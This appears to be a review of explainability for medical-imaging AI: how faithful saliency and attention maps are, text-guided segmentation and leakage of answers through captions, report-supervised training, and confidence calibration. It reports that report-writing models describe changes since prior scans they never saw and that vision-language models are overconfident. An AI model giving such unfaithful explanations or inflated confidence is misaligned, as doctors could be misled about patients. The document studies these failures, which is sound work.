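Researchers usually measure how well a heat map matches a radiologist's outline by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. To test whether the map shows the evidence the model used, they can delete pixels in the order the map ranks them, starting with the most important. If the map is faithful, the model's probability for the diagnosis should fall quickly.

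These two measures can rank methods differently. da Silva compared five methods on classifiers that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. Grad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, agreed best with pathologists' outlines. Its IoU was 0.52 on the most accurate classifier, while SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the output among the pixels, reached 0.46. But SHAP was more faithful to the classifiers, since deleting pixels in the order it ranked them lowered the classifiers' probabilities by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.57 for Grad-CAM++.

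The gaps are small, and the paper's statistics on the first one conflict. The confidence intervals for the two IoU scores don't overlap, yet the paired test gives a p-value of 0.12. Pixel tests can also give odd results. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, started from blurred brain scans and chest X-rays and restored the pixels each map ranked highest. On one of their two measures, random masks sometimes beat established methods.

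### Maps that survive a broken model

A map that explains a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this with general image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels.

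Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sends only positive gradients back through the network, produced nearly the same map with random weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a filter would trace the diaphragm and the border of the heart, where a radiologist would also look.

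After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map still showed a recognisable outline of a bird, but its division into positive and negative evidence no longer matched the original map's. Someone judging by eye could have accepted the randomised network's map as an explanation.

Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the model in some way. Failing it may be weaker evidence against a map than it first seemed, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked that object and passed the test.

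Arun and colleagues (2021) applied the randomisation test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They tested eight methods on classifiers for pneumothorax and pneumonia, and also checked whether the maps located the disease and stayed similar after the classifier was retrained. Every method failed at least one test. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven located the findings less well than a radiologist did. Because that comparison used only radiologists' outlines, it can't show whether a mismatch came from a poor map or from a classifier that relied on something other than the finding.

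### Attention maps in vision-language models

Attention maps are the usual heat maps for vision-language models. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked them against occlusion maps on chest X-rays from PadChest. They calculated the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if both rank the patches identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The correlation was −0.10 for MedGemma-4B, between −0.05 and −0.17 for fine-tuned versions of it, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, it was between 0.05 and 0.06 for the MedGemma models. These values are close to zero and their sign changes between datasets, so "almost unrelated" is a better description than "opposite", although Sadanandan and Behzadan emphasise the negative values. LLaVA-Rad's correlation of 0.14 on PadChest means little, because covering patches hardly affected its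 answers.

MedGemma's attention maps also understated how much the diseased area influenced its answers. Occlusion attributed 14.8% of the total influence to the area inside the radiologist's box, while the attention maps attributed 8.7% to it.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared maps with radiologists' outlines in 643 cases from Saporta and colleagues' CheXlocalize dataset. No method put more than 22% of a vision-language model's map inside the outline, whereas two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed the test of fitting the right outline better than shuffled maps did. But at least one of those classifiers put only 21% of its map inside the outline, and the brightest point of its map fell there 37.5% of the time, compared with 44% to 51% for the best MedGemma maps. The comparison with outlines is therefore much weaker evidence against the vision-language models than the comparison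 with occlusion.

Occlusion is an imperfect reference too. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered the radiologist's entire box, about two thirds of MedGemma 1.5's correct answers stayed correct, so covering one small patch will often change little.

### Keeping only cases with a known cause

To judge a map properly, researchers need cases in which they know what the model used. They can create such cases artificially, as Sun and colleagues did by retraining a COVID-19 classifier so that a small planted pattern decided its output. A good map should then mark the pattern. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, looked for cases with real findings instead.

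The researchers took 6,170 findings that experts had marked with boxes in three chest X-ray datasets (ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR). They turned each finding into a question, "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?", and put it to six open-weight models, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families. Each model answered once with a plain yes or no and once after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then filtered the answers in three steps.

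1. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, which always meant "Yes".
2. An image-editing program, RadEdit, repainted the marked area without the finding. They kept the case only if the model's answer changed.
3. RadEdit repainted everything outside the marked area, once to remove the finding and once to remove any abnormality. They kept the case only if the answer stayed the same both times.

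For a question about an effusion at the right base, for example, removing the effusion has to change the answer from "Yes" to "No", and repainting the rest of the chest has to leave it at "Yes". The filter left 3,940 cases, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning. Xiong and colleagues call the collection MedGround-Bench.

They used it to test 11 existing methods, covering attention, gradients, occlusion and prompting. They converted each map into boxes, then measured precision (the share of the map's area inside the expert's box) and recall (the share of the expert's box that the map covers). They also tested their own method, MedFocus. The table shows average percentages across the six models for some of the methods, with the models answering directly.

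| Method | ImaGenome precision | ImaGenome recall | ImaGenome IoU | VinDr-CXR precision | VinDr-CXR recall | VinDr-CXR IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best single head | 48.2 | 19.1 | 15.9 | 11.1 | 23.5 | 6.9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.3 | 99.9 | 39.2 | 7.7 | 100 | 7.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.8 | 80.6 | 34.5 | 12.0 | 68.9 | 8.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.4 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 15.1 | 30.4 | 9.4 |
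| Asking for coordinates | 15.2 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| Occlusion | 60.3 | 36.7 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 43.8 | 13.6 |
| MedFocus | 64.7 | 80.1 | 54.3 | 16.0 | 79.9 | 14.9 |

Gradient-weighted attention highlighted nearly all of the evidence experts had marked, with a recall of 99.9% on ImaGenome and 100% on the other two datasets, because it highlighted almost the whole X-ray. Its precision was 39% on ImaGenome, 23% on PadChest-GR and 8% on VinDr-CXR, about the same as for a box drawn around the entire image. It still had the highest IoU of the 11 existing methods on ImaGenome, because the expert boxes in that dataset are so large.

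Occlusion had the opposite problem on ImaGenome, with good precision but low recall. The low recall may partly understate how faithful its maps are, because ImaGenome's boxes surround whole anatomical regions, such as a lung. If a model used only the lower corner of the lung, a faithful map would mark that corner and miss most of the box. The filter shows that a model needed something in the marked area, but it doesn't show that the model needed all of it.

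Xiong and colleagues used the same brightness cut-off to turn every map into boxes, which could have put some methods at a disadvantage. When they tuned the cut-off for each method and model, average IoU across the datasets rose from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion and from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients. Both remained well below MedFocus, at 37.9%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of many methods. On ImaGenome, Grad-CAM++ fell from 30.5% to 23.7%, while MedFocus fell only from 54.3% to 53.0%.

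### Covering anatomy instead of squares

MedFocus is a form of occlusion that covers named parts of the chest instead of small squares. It begins with a normal X-ray on which 11 regions are marked, including each lung, the heart and each costophrenic angle. An algorithm matches the brightness patterns in this X-ray to those in the patient's, allowing for tissue that disease has added or removed, and uses the match to mark the same regions on the patient's X-ray. A segmentation model called MedSAM then refines their outlines.

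Next, MedFocus blacks out a box around each region in turn, and around four left-right pairs such as both lungs together. Each time, it measures how much less likely the model's original output has become:

$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c, q, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the scan, $\tilde{x}_c$ is the scan with region $c$ blacked out, $q$ is the question, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the original output. MedFocus selects the region with the largest $\Delta_c$. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9. Blacking out the right lung lowers it to 0.3, so $\Delta$ is $\log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10$. Blacking out the heart lowers it only to 0.85, so $\Delta$ is 0.06, and MedFocus selects the right lung. If blacking out a region never lowers the probability below three quarters of its original value, MedFocus marks the whole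 image.

MedFocus names a region, such as "right lung", which a doctor can understand and check more easily than a coloured blob. Some evidence that the model relies on these regions doesn't depend on expert boxes. In a subset of cases, blacking out the chosen region cut the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, compared with 0.57 when an equally large area elsewhere was blacked out. However, some gap was inevitable because MedFocus chooses the region whose removal has the largest effect.

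MedFocus's scores on ImaGenome also make it look better than it is because its 11 regions and the normal X-rays it uses as templates come from that dataset. It therefore chooses from a short list of the same kinds of region that the experts' boxes surround. On VinDr-CXR, many boxes mark small lesions, and for a nodule MedFocus can at best name the lung that contains it. Its lead over occlusion there shrinks to 14.9% against 13.6%, and occlusion is more precise. The lead on VinDr-CXR was larger for a seventh model, Lingshu-7B, at 26.7% against 20.1%, but that result is based on 41 questions.

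MedFocus selected the lungs in most cases on all three datasets. Xiong and colleagues didn't compare it with a rule that always marks both lungs. That comparison would have shown how much of its score comes from good outlines and how much from detecting what the model used.

They also report that MedFocus almost always finds an influential region when models reason step by step, and suggest that reasoning makes models engage more consistently with the anatomy. The result may instead come from the formula, which adds up the losses over every token, so long outputs reach the threshold easily. In a rationale of 100 tokens, a 0.3% fall in the probability of each token is enough. A region can also rank highest because it affects the wording of the rationale, even if removing it wouldn't change the final "Yes".

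### What the filter leaves out

MedGround-Bench contains only cases in which the model needed the marked area, so its scores don't measure how often models use the right evidence. Xiong and colleagues kept 3,940 cases, about 5% of the combinations of question, model and output mode they started with. That 5% isn't an estimate of how often models rely on the finding, because the filter also removed cases in which the editing program left traces of the disease or a sign elsewhere in the chest was enough to support the answer.

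The share of questions that passed still varied by model and dataset. When the models answered ImaGenome questions directly, 19.9% passed for MedGemma-4B and 3.0% for the general-purpose Gemma3-4B, even though Gemma answered far more of the questions correctly. A habit of answering "Yes" would explain both Gemma's higher accuracy and its lower pass rate. ImaGenome's images come from MIMIC-CXR, which was part of MedGemma's training data. MedGemma had no advantage on VinDr-CXR, where 4.4% of questions passed, compared with 5.1% for Gemma.

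The filter also removes every wrong answer, which is reasonable because nobody knows what a correct heat map for a wrong answer should look like. But a doctor needs help most when the model has missed a finding or reported one that isn't there, and these results don't show how any of the methods perform in those cases.

### A cleaner test on pathology slides

Pathology models allow a cleaner experiment than X-ray models do, because editing an X-ray can change a model's prediction just by making the image look unnatural. A digital pathology slide is so large that developers cut it into thousands of patches. One network turns each patch into numbers, and a second combines them into a prediction for the whole slide. Since slides vary in size, the second network accepts any number of patches, so researchers can leave some out without editing the image.

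Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, used this to compare six explanation methods. For each slide and method, they sorted the patches by their heat map scores and removed them in 100 steps, once starting with the highest scores and once with the lowest. Their measure of faithfulness is

$$\text{SRG} = \text{average output}_{\text{lowest first}} - \text{average output}_{\text{highest first}}$$

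If a heat map is faithful, removing the highest-scored patches first degrades the prediction much sooner than removing the lowest-scored patches first, so the difference between the two results is large. With random scores, the difference should be close to zero. The comparison covered all 60 combinations of ten datasets, two patch encoders and three designs for the second network. The tasks included finding tumours and predicting gene activity and survival.

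Attention maps, the most common choice for these models, were unfaithful in almost all settings and performed similarly to random scores. Three methods did consistently better. In a ranking of the six methods and random scores, where 1 is best, "Single", which runs the second network on one patch at a time, averaged 1.8. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network layer by layer, averaged 2.1, and integrated gradients averaged 2.8. The other three methods, including attention, averaged between 4.4 and 5.9.

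Attention weights are always positive, so an attention map can't show which tissue raised a prediction and which lowered it. In a model that predicts a DNA-repair defect in breast cancer, the attention map highlighted much the same tissue as the better methods. In a kidney cancer survival model, it highlighted considerably different tissue than those methods did.

These models were slide classifiers rather than vision-language models. The maps explain only the second network, so they show which patches mattered but not what mattered within a patch. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the most faithful method for transformer models, while Single was the most faithful for a newer design called Mamba. A laboratory would therefore have to repeat the comparison on its own model, but would not need a pathologist to outline anything.

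## What clinical report text adds to segmentation and to explanations

Many recent segmentation models use a written description of the lesion to help draw its outline, so the outline may depend more on the description than on the scan. The outline's sharp edge still makes it look like firmer evidence than a blurry heat map.

Imaging models use clinical text in three ways. Some models take a description as input alongside every scan, and only these still need the text when a hospital uses them. Some developers use radiology reports only during training, to teach a model what to outline. Models that write explanations have usually learned from reports how such text should sound.

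### An outline from a scan and a sentence

An ordinary segmentation model has an image encoder and a decoder, which turns the encoder's features into a mask that marks each pixel as lesion or background. A text-guided model adds a second encoder for the words and a fusion step that combines the two. Han, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Localization-Infused Vision-Language Semantic Fusion for Text-Guided Medical Image Segmentation*, write this as

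$$\hat{Y} = D\big(F(E_v(X),\, E_t(T))\big)$$

where $X$ is the scan, $T$ the text, $E_v$ and $E_t$ the two encoders, $F$ the fusion step, $D$ the decoder and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted mask.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *LViT*, began this line of work with scans of COVID-19 infection. A typical description reads "Bilateral pulmonary infection, two infected areas, upper left lung and upper right lung." LViT turns each word into a list of 768 numbers, adds the result to the image features and passes the sum through transformer layers. A parallel convolutional network preserves fine detail such as edges, receives the combined features at each level and produces the segmentation mask. Later models mostly use cross-attention, which updates each image patch with information from the words most relevant to it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TGC-Net*, object that stacking many such layers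 means training many parameters on rather small datasets.

Researchers usually score the masks with the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ is the predicted area and $B$ the reference area. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the Dice score is 80%.

On QaTa-COV19, a set of 9,258 chest X-rays with outlined infections, LViT scored 83.66% when trained with text and 81.12% when trained without it. This is a fair measure of what text adds, because each version was trained on the kinds of input it would get. The gain of about 2.5 points is modest compared with the variation between training runs. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 1.9 points without text and 0.8 with it.

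### What happens when the words change

A model may depend heavily on text even when the text improves its segmentation only slightly. Liu, Zhu and Shi (2026), in *Characterizing Text Branch Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Segmentation via Evidence Decoupling*, measured this dependence by changing the text after training. They built segmentation models from five pretrained pairs of image and text encoders: the general-purpose CLIP and four related medical models. The four datasets contained brain tumours on MRI, breast ultrasound images, colonoscopy images of polyps, and photographs of skin lesions.

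They first compared four fusion methods, ranging from simply joining the image and text features to cross-attention. The choice of method made little difference. For each encoder pair, the best and worst differed by 0.5 to 2.8 Dice points, averaged over the datasets.

The researchers then tested the trained models under five text conditions: the original text, no text, a description of another image, the original without its location words, and a description that contradicted itself. The table shows Dice scores (%) for the models that use the MedCLIP encoders and for U-Net, a standard segmentation model that takes no text.

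| Images | U-Net (image only) | MedCLIP, original text | No text | Another image's text | No location words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 86.34 | 91.61 | 40.76 | 60.05 | 90.88 |
| Breast ultrasound | 68.12 | 82.43 | 54.50 | 56.06 | 71.58 |
| Colonoscopy | 80.87 | 91.32 | 78.86 | 88.93 | 89.60 |
| Skin | 88.39 | 93.71 | 89.76 | 91.81 | 92.51 |

On brain MRI, the MedCLIP model scored about 5 points higher than U-Net when given the original text. Its score fell by 51 points without the text, and to 14.73% with contradictory text. U-Net scored 86.34% from the scans alone, which shows that they contain most of what a model needs to find these tumours, but the MedCLIP model had evidently not learned to find them without text.

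The 5-point gain is a rough estimate of what the text contributes, because U-Net and MedCLIP have different image encoders and MedCLIP's had already been trained on chest X-rays. A cleaner comparison would retrain the MedCLIP model without text, as Li and colleagues did with LViT. The 51-point loss may also exaggerate how much the model depends on the content of the text, because training never included an empty description. Another image's text gave a better result than no text, which could be because the empty input itself caused some of the loss or because the borrowed descriptions were partly right.

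Removing the location words hardly affected the brain MRI results but lowered the breast ultrasound score by 11 points. Liu and colleagues infer that the important words for brain MRI describe the type of lesion and whether there is one. On skin photographs, the MedCLIP model's score fell by only 4 points without any text and stayed above U-Net's. The CLIP model's score fell from 92.37% to 49.37% on the same photographs, so the images alone don't explain MedCLIP's small drop.

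Liu and colleagues also built a decoder that splits the model's internal evidence into an image map and a text map. In the final layer, the combined map looked almost the same as the image map, so they concluded that image evidence dominates. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 51-point loss. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the decoder mixes text into its deeper layers, whose output feeds the later "image" map. Like an attention map, the image map can appear to show what the model used when it does not. Liu and colleagues warn that the maps show learned representations rather than the true contribution of each input.

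Other text-guided models depend on the text much less. Han and colleagues' model, LoG, predicts roughly which patches contain the lesion, then uses that prediction to guide the outline. Its average Dice score on chest X-rays, CT slices and colonoscopy images was 88.96% with text and 85.99% without. Keeping only the first four tokens of each description, which usually cover just the diagnosis, gave 86.61%. Keeping eight, enough to include the main location words, gave 88.42%. Location therefore accounts for most of the text's benefit in LoG, unlike in the brain MRI test.

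Even without text, LoG did better than all five image-only models compared, the best of which averaged 79.40%. With text, LoG leads that model by 9.6 points, and the text accounts for about a third of that lead. Han and colleagues say that predicting the lesion's location is itself a main source of the improvement.

### Where the words come from

A text description can help a model only if it exists before the model runs. Several benchmarks use descriptions that could not exist by then, because they were produced from the reference outline the model is supposed to predict.

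Liu and colleagues took all their descriptions from the public repository of MedCLIPSeg, another text-guided model. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) traces the colonoscopy and breast ultrasound captions in that collection to the reference masks. One caption describes a polyp as small, pink and round, and places it on the right. The word "small" tells the model that the mask covers less than 8% of the image. In the 224 by 224 pixel images that Liu and colleagues used, that limits the polyp to about 4,000 pixels. The paper calls this "extent leakage" and reports that, when the caption contains the word "small", a published model outlines a small polyp almost exactly. A doctor could also type "small" after a glance at the screen, but would be judging the size by eye, because there would be no outline yet to measure against the 8% threshold.

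The colonoscopy and ultrasound scores in the table are therefore poor guides to clinical performance. The brain MRI result, which depends most on text, is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe those captions only as curated, so the captions may reveal the answer, or the model may have learned to rely on ordinary descriptions.

The QaTa-COV19 text leaks the answer less directly. Li and colleagues had professionals describe the X-rays for the dataset, including whether both lungs were infected, how many areas were affected and roughly where. The researchers then checked the text against the reference masks to rule out large discrepancies, so the masks could still influence the text. None of it comes from a report that a radiologist wrote while treating a patient. Han and colleagues present clinical reports as routinely available alongside scans, but they test LoG on these purpose-made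 descriptions and acknowledge that real reports are more varied and noisier. The consistent format seems to matter, because shuffling the order of the phrases lowered LViT's score on QaTa-COV19 by 1.25 points, about half of what the text had added.

Leaked information doesn't always raise scores much. For *TextBraTS*, Shi, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 369 brain MRI scans and their reference outlines, converted to video, and had it draft descriptions. Experts then corrected the drafts while viewing the same outlines. With this text, their model averaged a Dice score of 85.3%, compared with 84.1% for the best image-only models. A phrase such as "frontal lobe" probably adds little for a model that already detects a large tumour there. The method of combining text and images mattered more than in Liu and colleagues' tests. The simplest fusion method scored 81.6%, while the underlying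 image model scored 83.8% without text.

Real diagnostic text may add even less. In *Multi-Sequence Parotid Gland Lesion Segmentation via Expert Text-Guided Segment Anything Model*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a segmentation model the side and size of the lesion from expert reports on MRI scans of the parotid, a salivary gland in front of the ear. This raised the Dice score by 0.2 to 0.6 points, depending on the type of MRI image, at the hospital that supplied the training data. At two other hospitals, a generic sentence saying only that the image contained a parotid gland matched or beat the expert text in seven of eight comparisons.

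Text from a real report also raises a problem of timing, because a radiologist who has written "lesion in the left parotid gland, 29 by 25 by 35 mm" has already found the lesion. A model that needs this sentence can't help detect the lesion, though it might save time in measuring it or planning treatment. *ReportMedSAM* (Du, Arvanitis and colleagues, 2026) uses the report only to select which abdominal organs to outline, so the text reveals nothing about a lesion's shape. Its model averaged a Dice score of 64.7% whether the text used common names or medical adjectives. The general-purpose model SAM3 scored 73.7% for "liver" but only 16.5% for "hepatic", and such sensitivity to synonyms would make it awkward to use with real reports.

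### Learning to outline from reports

A model that uses reports only in training can't depend on a written description when a hospital uses it. Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Report Supervision*, train such a model for kidney and pancreatic tumours on CT, extending their 2025 method. They use reports because hospitals already hold hundreds of thousands of them, while outlining one tumour in a 3D scan can take a radiologist 30 minutes. The largest private collection of pancreatic tumour outlines, with 3,488, took eight radiologists five years. Benchmark labels extracted from reports usually record only whether a disease is present, but this method also uses the number, size and location of the tumours.

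1. A language model reads each report once and extracts the tumours' number, diameters and locations. In a radiologist's check of 447 reports, it was 96% accurate.
2. A separate segmentation model marks the organs, and for the pancreas also its head, body and tail.
3. The tumour model learns from ordinary outlines where they exist. For the other scans, training penalises any mismatch between its mask and the report.

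One penalty, the Volume Loss, compares the volume the model marked, $V_s$, with the volume the report implies, $V_r$, both in cubic millimetres:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \frac{|V_s - V_r|}{V_s + V_r + 500} - t\right)$$

Here $t$ is the value of the fraction when the marked volume is 10% too small, so small discrepancies carry no penalty. If a report gives only one diameter $d$, the method treats the tumour as a sphere of volume $\pi d^3/6$, so a 20 mm tumour has a volume of about 4,190 mm³. For this tumour, a model that marks nothing gets a penalty of 0.84, and one that marks 3,000 mm³ gets 0.11.

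Volume alone doesn't determine where in the organ the tumour lies. The second penalty, the Ball Loss, slides a ball of the reported diameter through the organ to find the position where the model's tumour probabilities have the highest sum. Training then raises the probabilities of the most likely points inside that ball and lowers those elsewhere, except in a narrow margin. The tumour's size and the part of the organ it is in come from the report, but its exact position is based on the model's current predictions.

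Training could therefore reinforce a wrong guess of the right size, but the results suggest this doesn't happen often enough to cancel the benefit. Bassi and colleagues tested the model on 100 CT scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data, half of them with pancreatic tumours that radiologists had outlined. Adding about 2,200 reports of pancreatic tumours to 50 outlines raised the Dice score from 38% to 49%. With 344 outlines, it rose from 51% to 59%, and the model found 94% of the tumours instead of 78%, with no more false alarms. Two methods that are more commonly used were less effective with the same reports. Pretraining a model to match scans with reports gave 55%, and adding a classification task gave 38%.

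The direction of the improvement is more certain than its size, because the paper's separate Dice scores for small and large tumours (25% and 33% for the best model) don't fit the overall score of 59%. With only 50 outlines, sensitivity (the share of tumours found) rose from 47% to 73% on a second test set, but specificity (the share of tumour-free scans correctly left unmarked) fell from 77% to 59%.

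Reports still helped when outlines were plentiful. Bassi and colleagues added 28,295 scans with reports of pancreatic tumours to the 3,488 outlines. On scans from a Swiss hospital, sensitivity rose from 72% to 80% and specificity stayed at 86%.

A model that learns from reports can also learn their omissions. Bassi and colleagues cite research in which radiologists missed more than half of small pancreatic tumours at first reading. When a report mentions no tumour in the pancreas, training penalises the model for marking one, even if it is there. The method still performed well when the researchers introduced errors into up to 10% of the tumour reports, but these errors may differ from real ones, because radiologists tend to miss faint tumours. Later reports on the same patients could reveal tumours that the first one missed. Bassi and colleagues mention follow-up work that trains on such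 reports, and *RT-Super* (2026) also learns segmentation from scans and reports collected over time.

### Earlier scans that the model never saw

Radiologists often have a patient's earlier X-ray beside the new one, and write sentences such as "the right effusion has decreased since the previous study". Ramesh (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, explains that report-writing models trained on such reports also refer to earlier examinations, even when there weren't any.

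The cause is the training data rather than poor image reading. Suppose the model receives only today's X-ray, but the report it must imitate contains the word "decreased". Training rewards the model for giving that word a high probability, even though a single image can't show a change. The model learns how often radiologists write "decreased", "unchanged" or "new" about similar images and generates whichever fits best.

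This is a rare case in which a reader can recognise an unfaithful explanation without running an experiment. A model that received only one image had nothing to compare it with, so a sentence about change can't describe how it reached its answer. The mistake can also do harm, because a doctor who believes that a finding is "unchanged" may not follow it up when it is in fact new.

Ramesh tried two ways of cleaning the training reports in MIMIC-CXR. In one, GPT-3 saw a few examples and then rewrote the reports without comparisons to earlier examinations. In the other, a smaller language model, BioBERT, marked the words that referred to earlier examinations so that a program could delete them. Deletion seems riskier, because cutting "the effusion has resolved" to "the effusion" would reverse the report's meaning. A report-writing model retrained on the cleaned data reached a BERTScore of 0.2351,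 an improvement of 2.57 percentage points. BERTScore measures how closely generated text resembles a reference text, so it doesn't show how often the retrained model still referred to earlier scans that didn't exist.

Developers could instead give the model the earlier scan when one exists. Its statements about change could then be true, and researchers could test them by swapping in a different earlier scan. Cleaning the text removes plainly impossible sentences but gives the model no new reason to base the rest on the image. Training on reports can also teach a model to mention symptoms, blood tests or anything else the radiologist knew from outside the image, and many of those statements would be harder to recognise as invented.

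### What an outline can establish

An outline is easier to check than a sentence about change, because the radiologist can compare it directly with the scan. How much the outline reveals about the diagnosis depends on how the system produced them both. When a vision-language model draws a box and answers a question separately, the box may not have influenced the answer. When a segmentation model reports a tumour because it has marked one, the result is based on the mask, so moving or deleting the mask would change the result.

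Even then, the mask doesn't show what made the area look like a tumour, so a shortcut like the chest drain could go unnoticed. A mask may also be good enough to point to a tumour but too inaccurate to measure it. Bassi and colleagues' model found 94% of the tumours in the test with 344 outlines, and its masks overlapped the outlines by 59% on average. An accurate outline of a pleural effusion also doesn't show whether heart failure, infection or cancer caused the fluid.

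Text-guided models call for further caution because agreement between the text and the model's outline is no evidence that the text was right. If a radiologist types "small effusion at the right base" and the model outlines a small area at the right base, the model may have taken both the size and the side from the sentence, much as planted text cues swayed the answers and rationales of vision-language models. The radiologist can still judge whether the outline fits the fluid on the film.

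## Whether stated confidence matches how often the model is right

People who hold the validation view may prefer a confidence statement, such as "pleural effusion, 90%", to a written explanation, because researchers can test the stated confidence against the correct answers. It may also be a safer guide than a rationale. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study from Seoul National University Hospital in which high model confidence was associated with correct decisions, while good rationales could also lead readers to accept wrong suggestions. But a confidence statement is still a self-report, and most models are overconfident.

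### Four signals that can disagree

For a yes-or-no question, software can read the probability that the model gave to the token "Yes". This token probability needs almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers. It works poorly for free text, because "pleural effusion" and "fluid around the lung" are the same diagnosis in different tokens, and the model splits the probability between them.

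A prompt can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even with closed commercial models, and doctors find the percentage easy to read. But the model generates "90%" the same way it generates any other text. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, point out that the wording of the prompt, the output format and the rewards used in training can all affect the number.

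Another option is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) used 20 runs per question and grouped free-text answers that meant the same thing. If 18 of 20 runs give "effusion", the confidence is 90%. The drawback is that this takes 20 times as much computation as asking once.

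A rationale's wording also conveys confidence, since "clearly shows an effusion" sounds more certain than "possible small effusion." To test whether this confidence matches accuracy, researchers must first score it as a number, but the radiologists who graded it for Moll and colleagues agreed poorly with one another.

These signals can differ widely for the same X-ray. Suppose a model that reasons before answering is run 20 times. In 14 runs it describes a blunted costophrenic angle and concludes "Yes", and in the other six it describes a sharp angle and concludes "No". Agreement across runs is 70%. But within each run the description almost determines the answer, so the token probability might be 99% for "Yes" in one run and 99% for "No" in another. The same model might write "90%" when asked for a number and "possible small effusion" in its rationale. A doctor normally sees only one run,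 so they can't tell that a second run might have reversed the diagnosis.

### Calibration, worked through

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

To test this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

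$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here are 100 invented answers to questions about effusions.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.12. On average, the confidence is off by 12 percentage points, always because it is too high.

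The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.95², or about 0.90, to the sum, while one given with 60% confidence adds 0.36. The score for the 100 answers is 0.20, and a perfect score is 0.

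Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. The invented model is right 75% of the time, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 75%, its ECE would be zero, but a doctor couldn't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model that always gives 75% scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the model in the table scores 0.59, which is poor.

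### Measurements on medical images

Byun and colleagues tested eight open-weight, general-purpose vision-language models on questions from VQA-RAD and two similar sets, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. They measured confidence as agreement across 20 runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
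| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 |

All eight models were overconfident, and larger models were no better. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, accuracy and stated confidence both rose by about 9 points, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Stated percentages were generally less reliable than agreement between runs. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence averaged 0.24 on questions with a fixed set of answers and 0.42 on open-ended ones.

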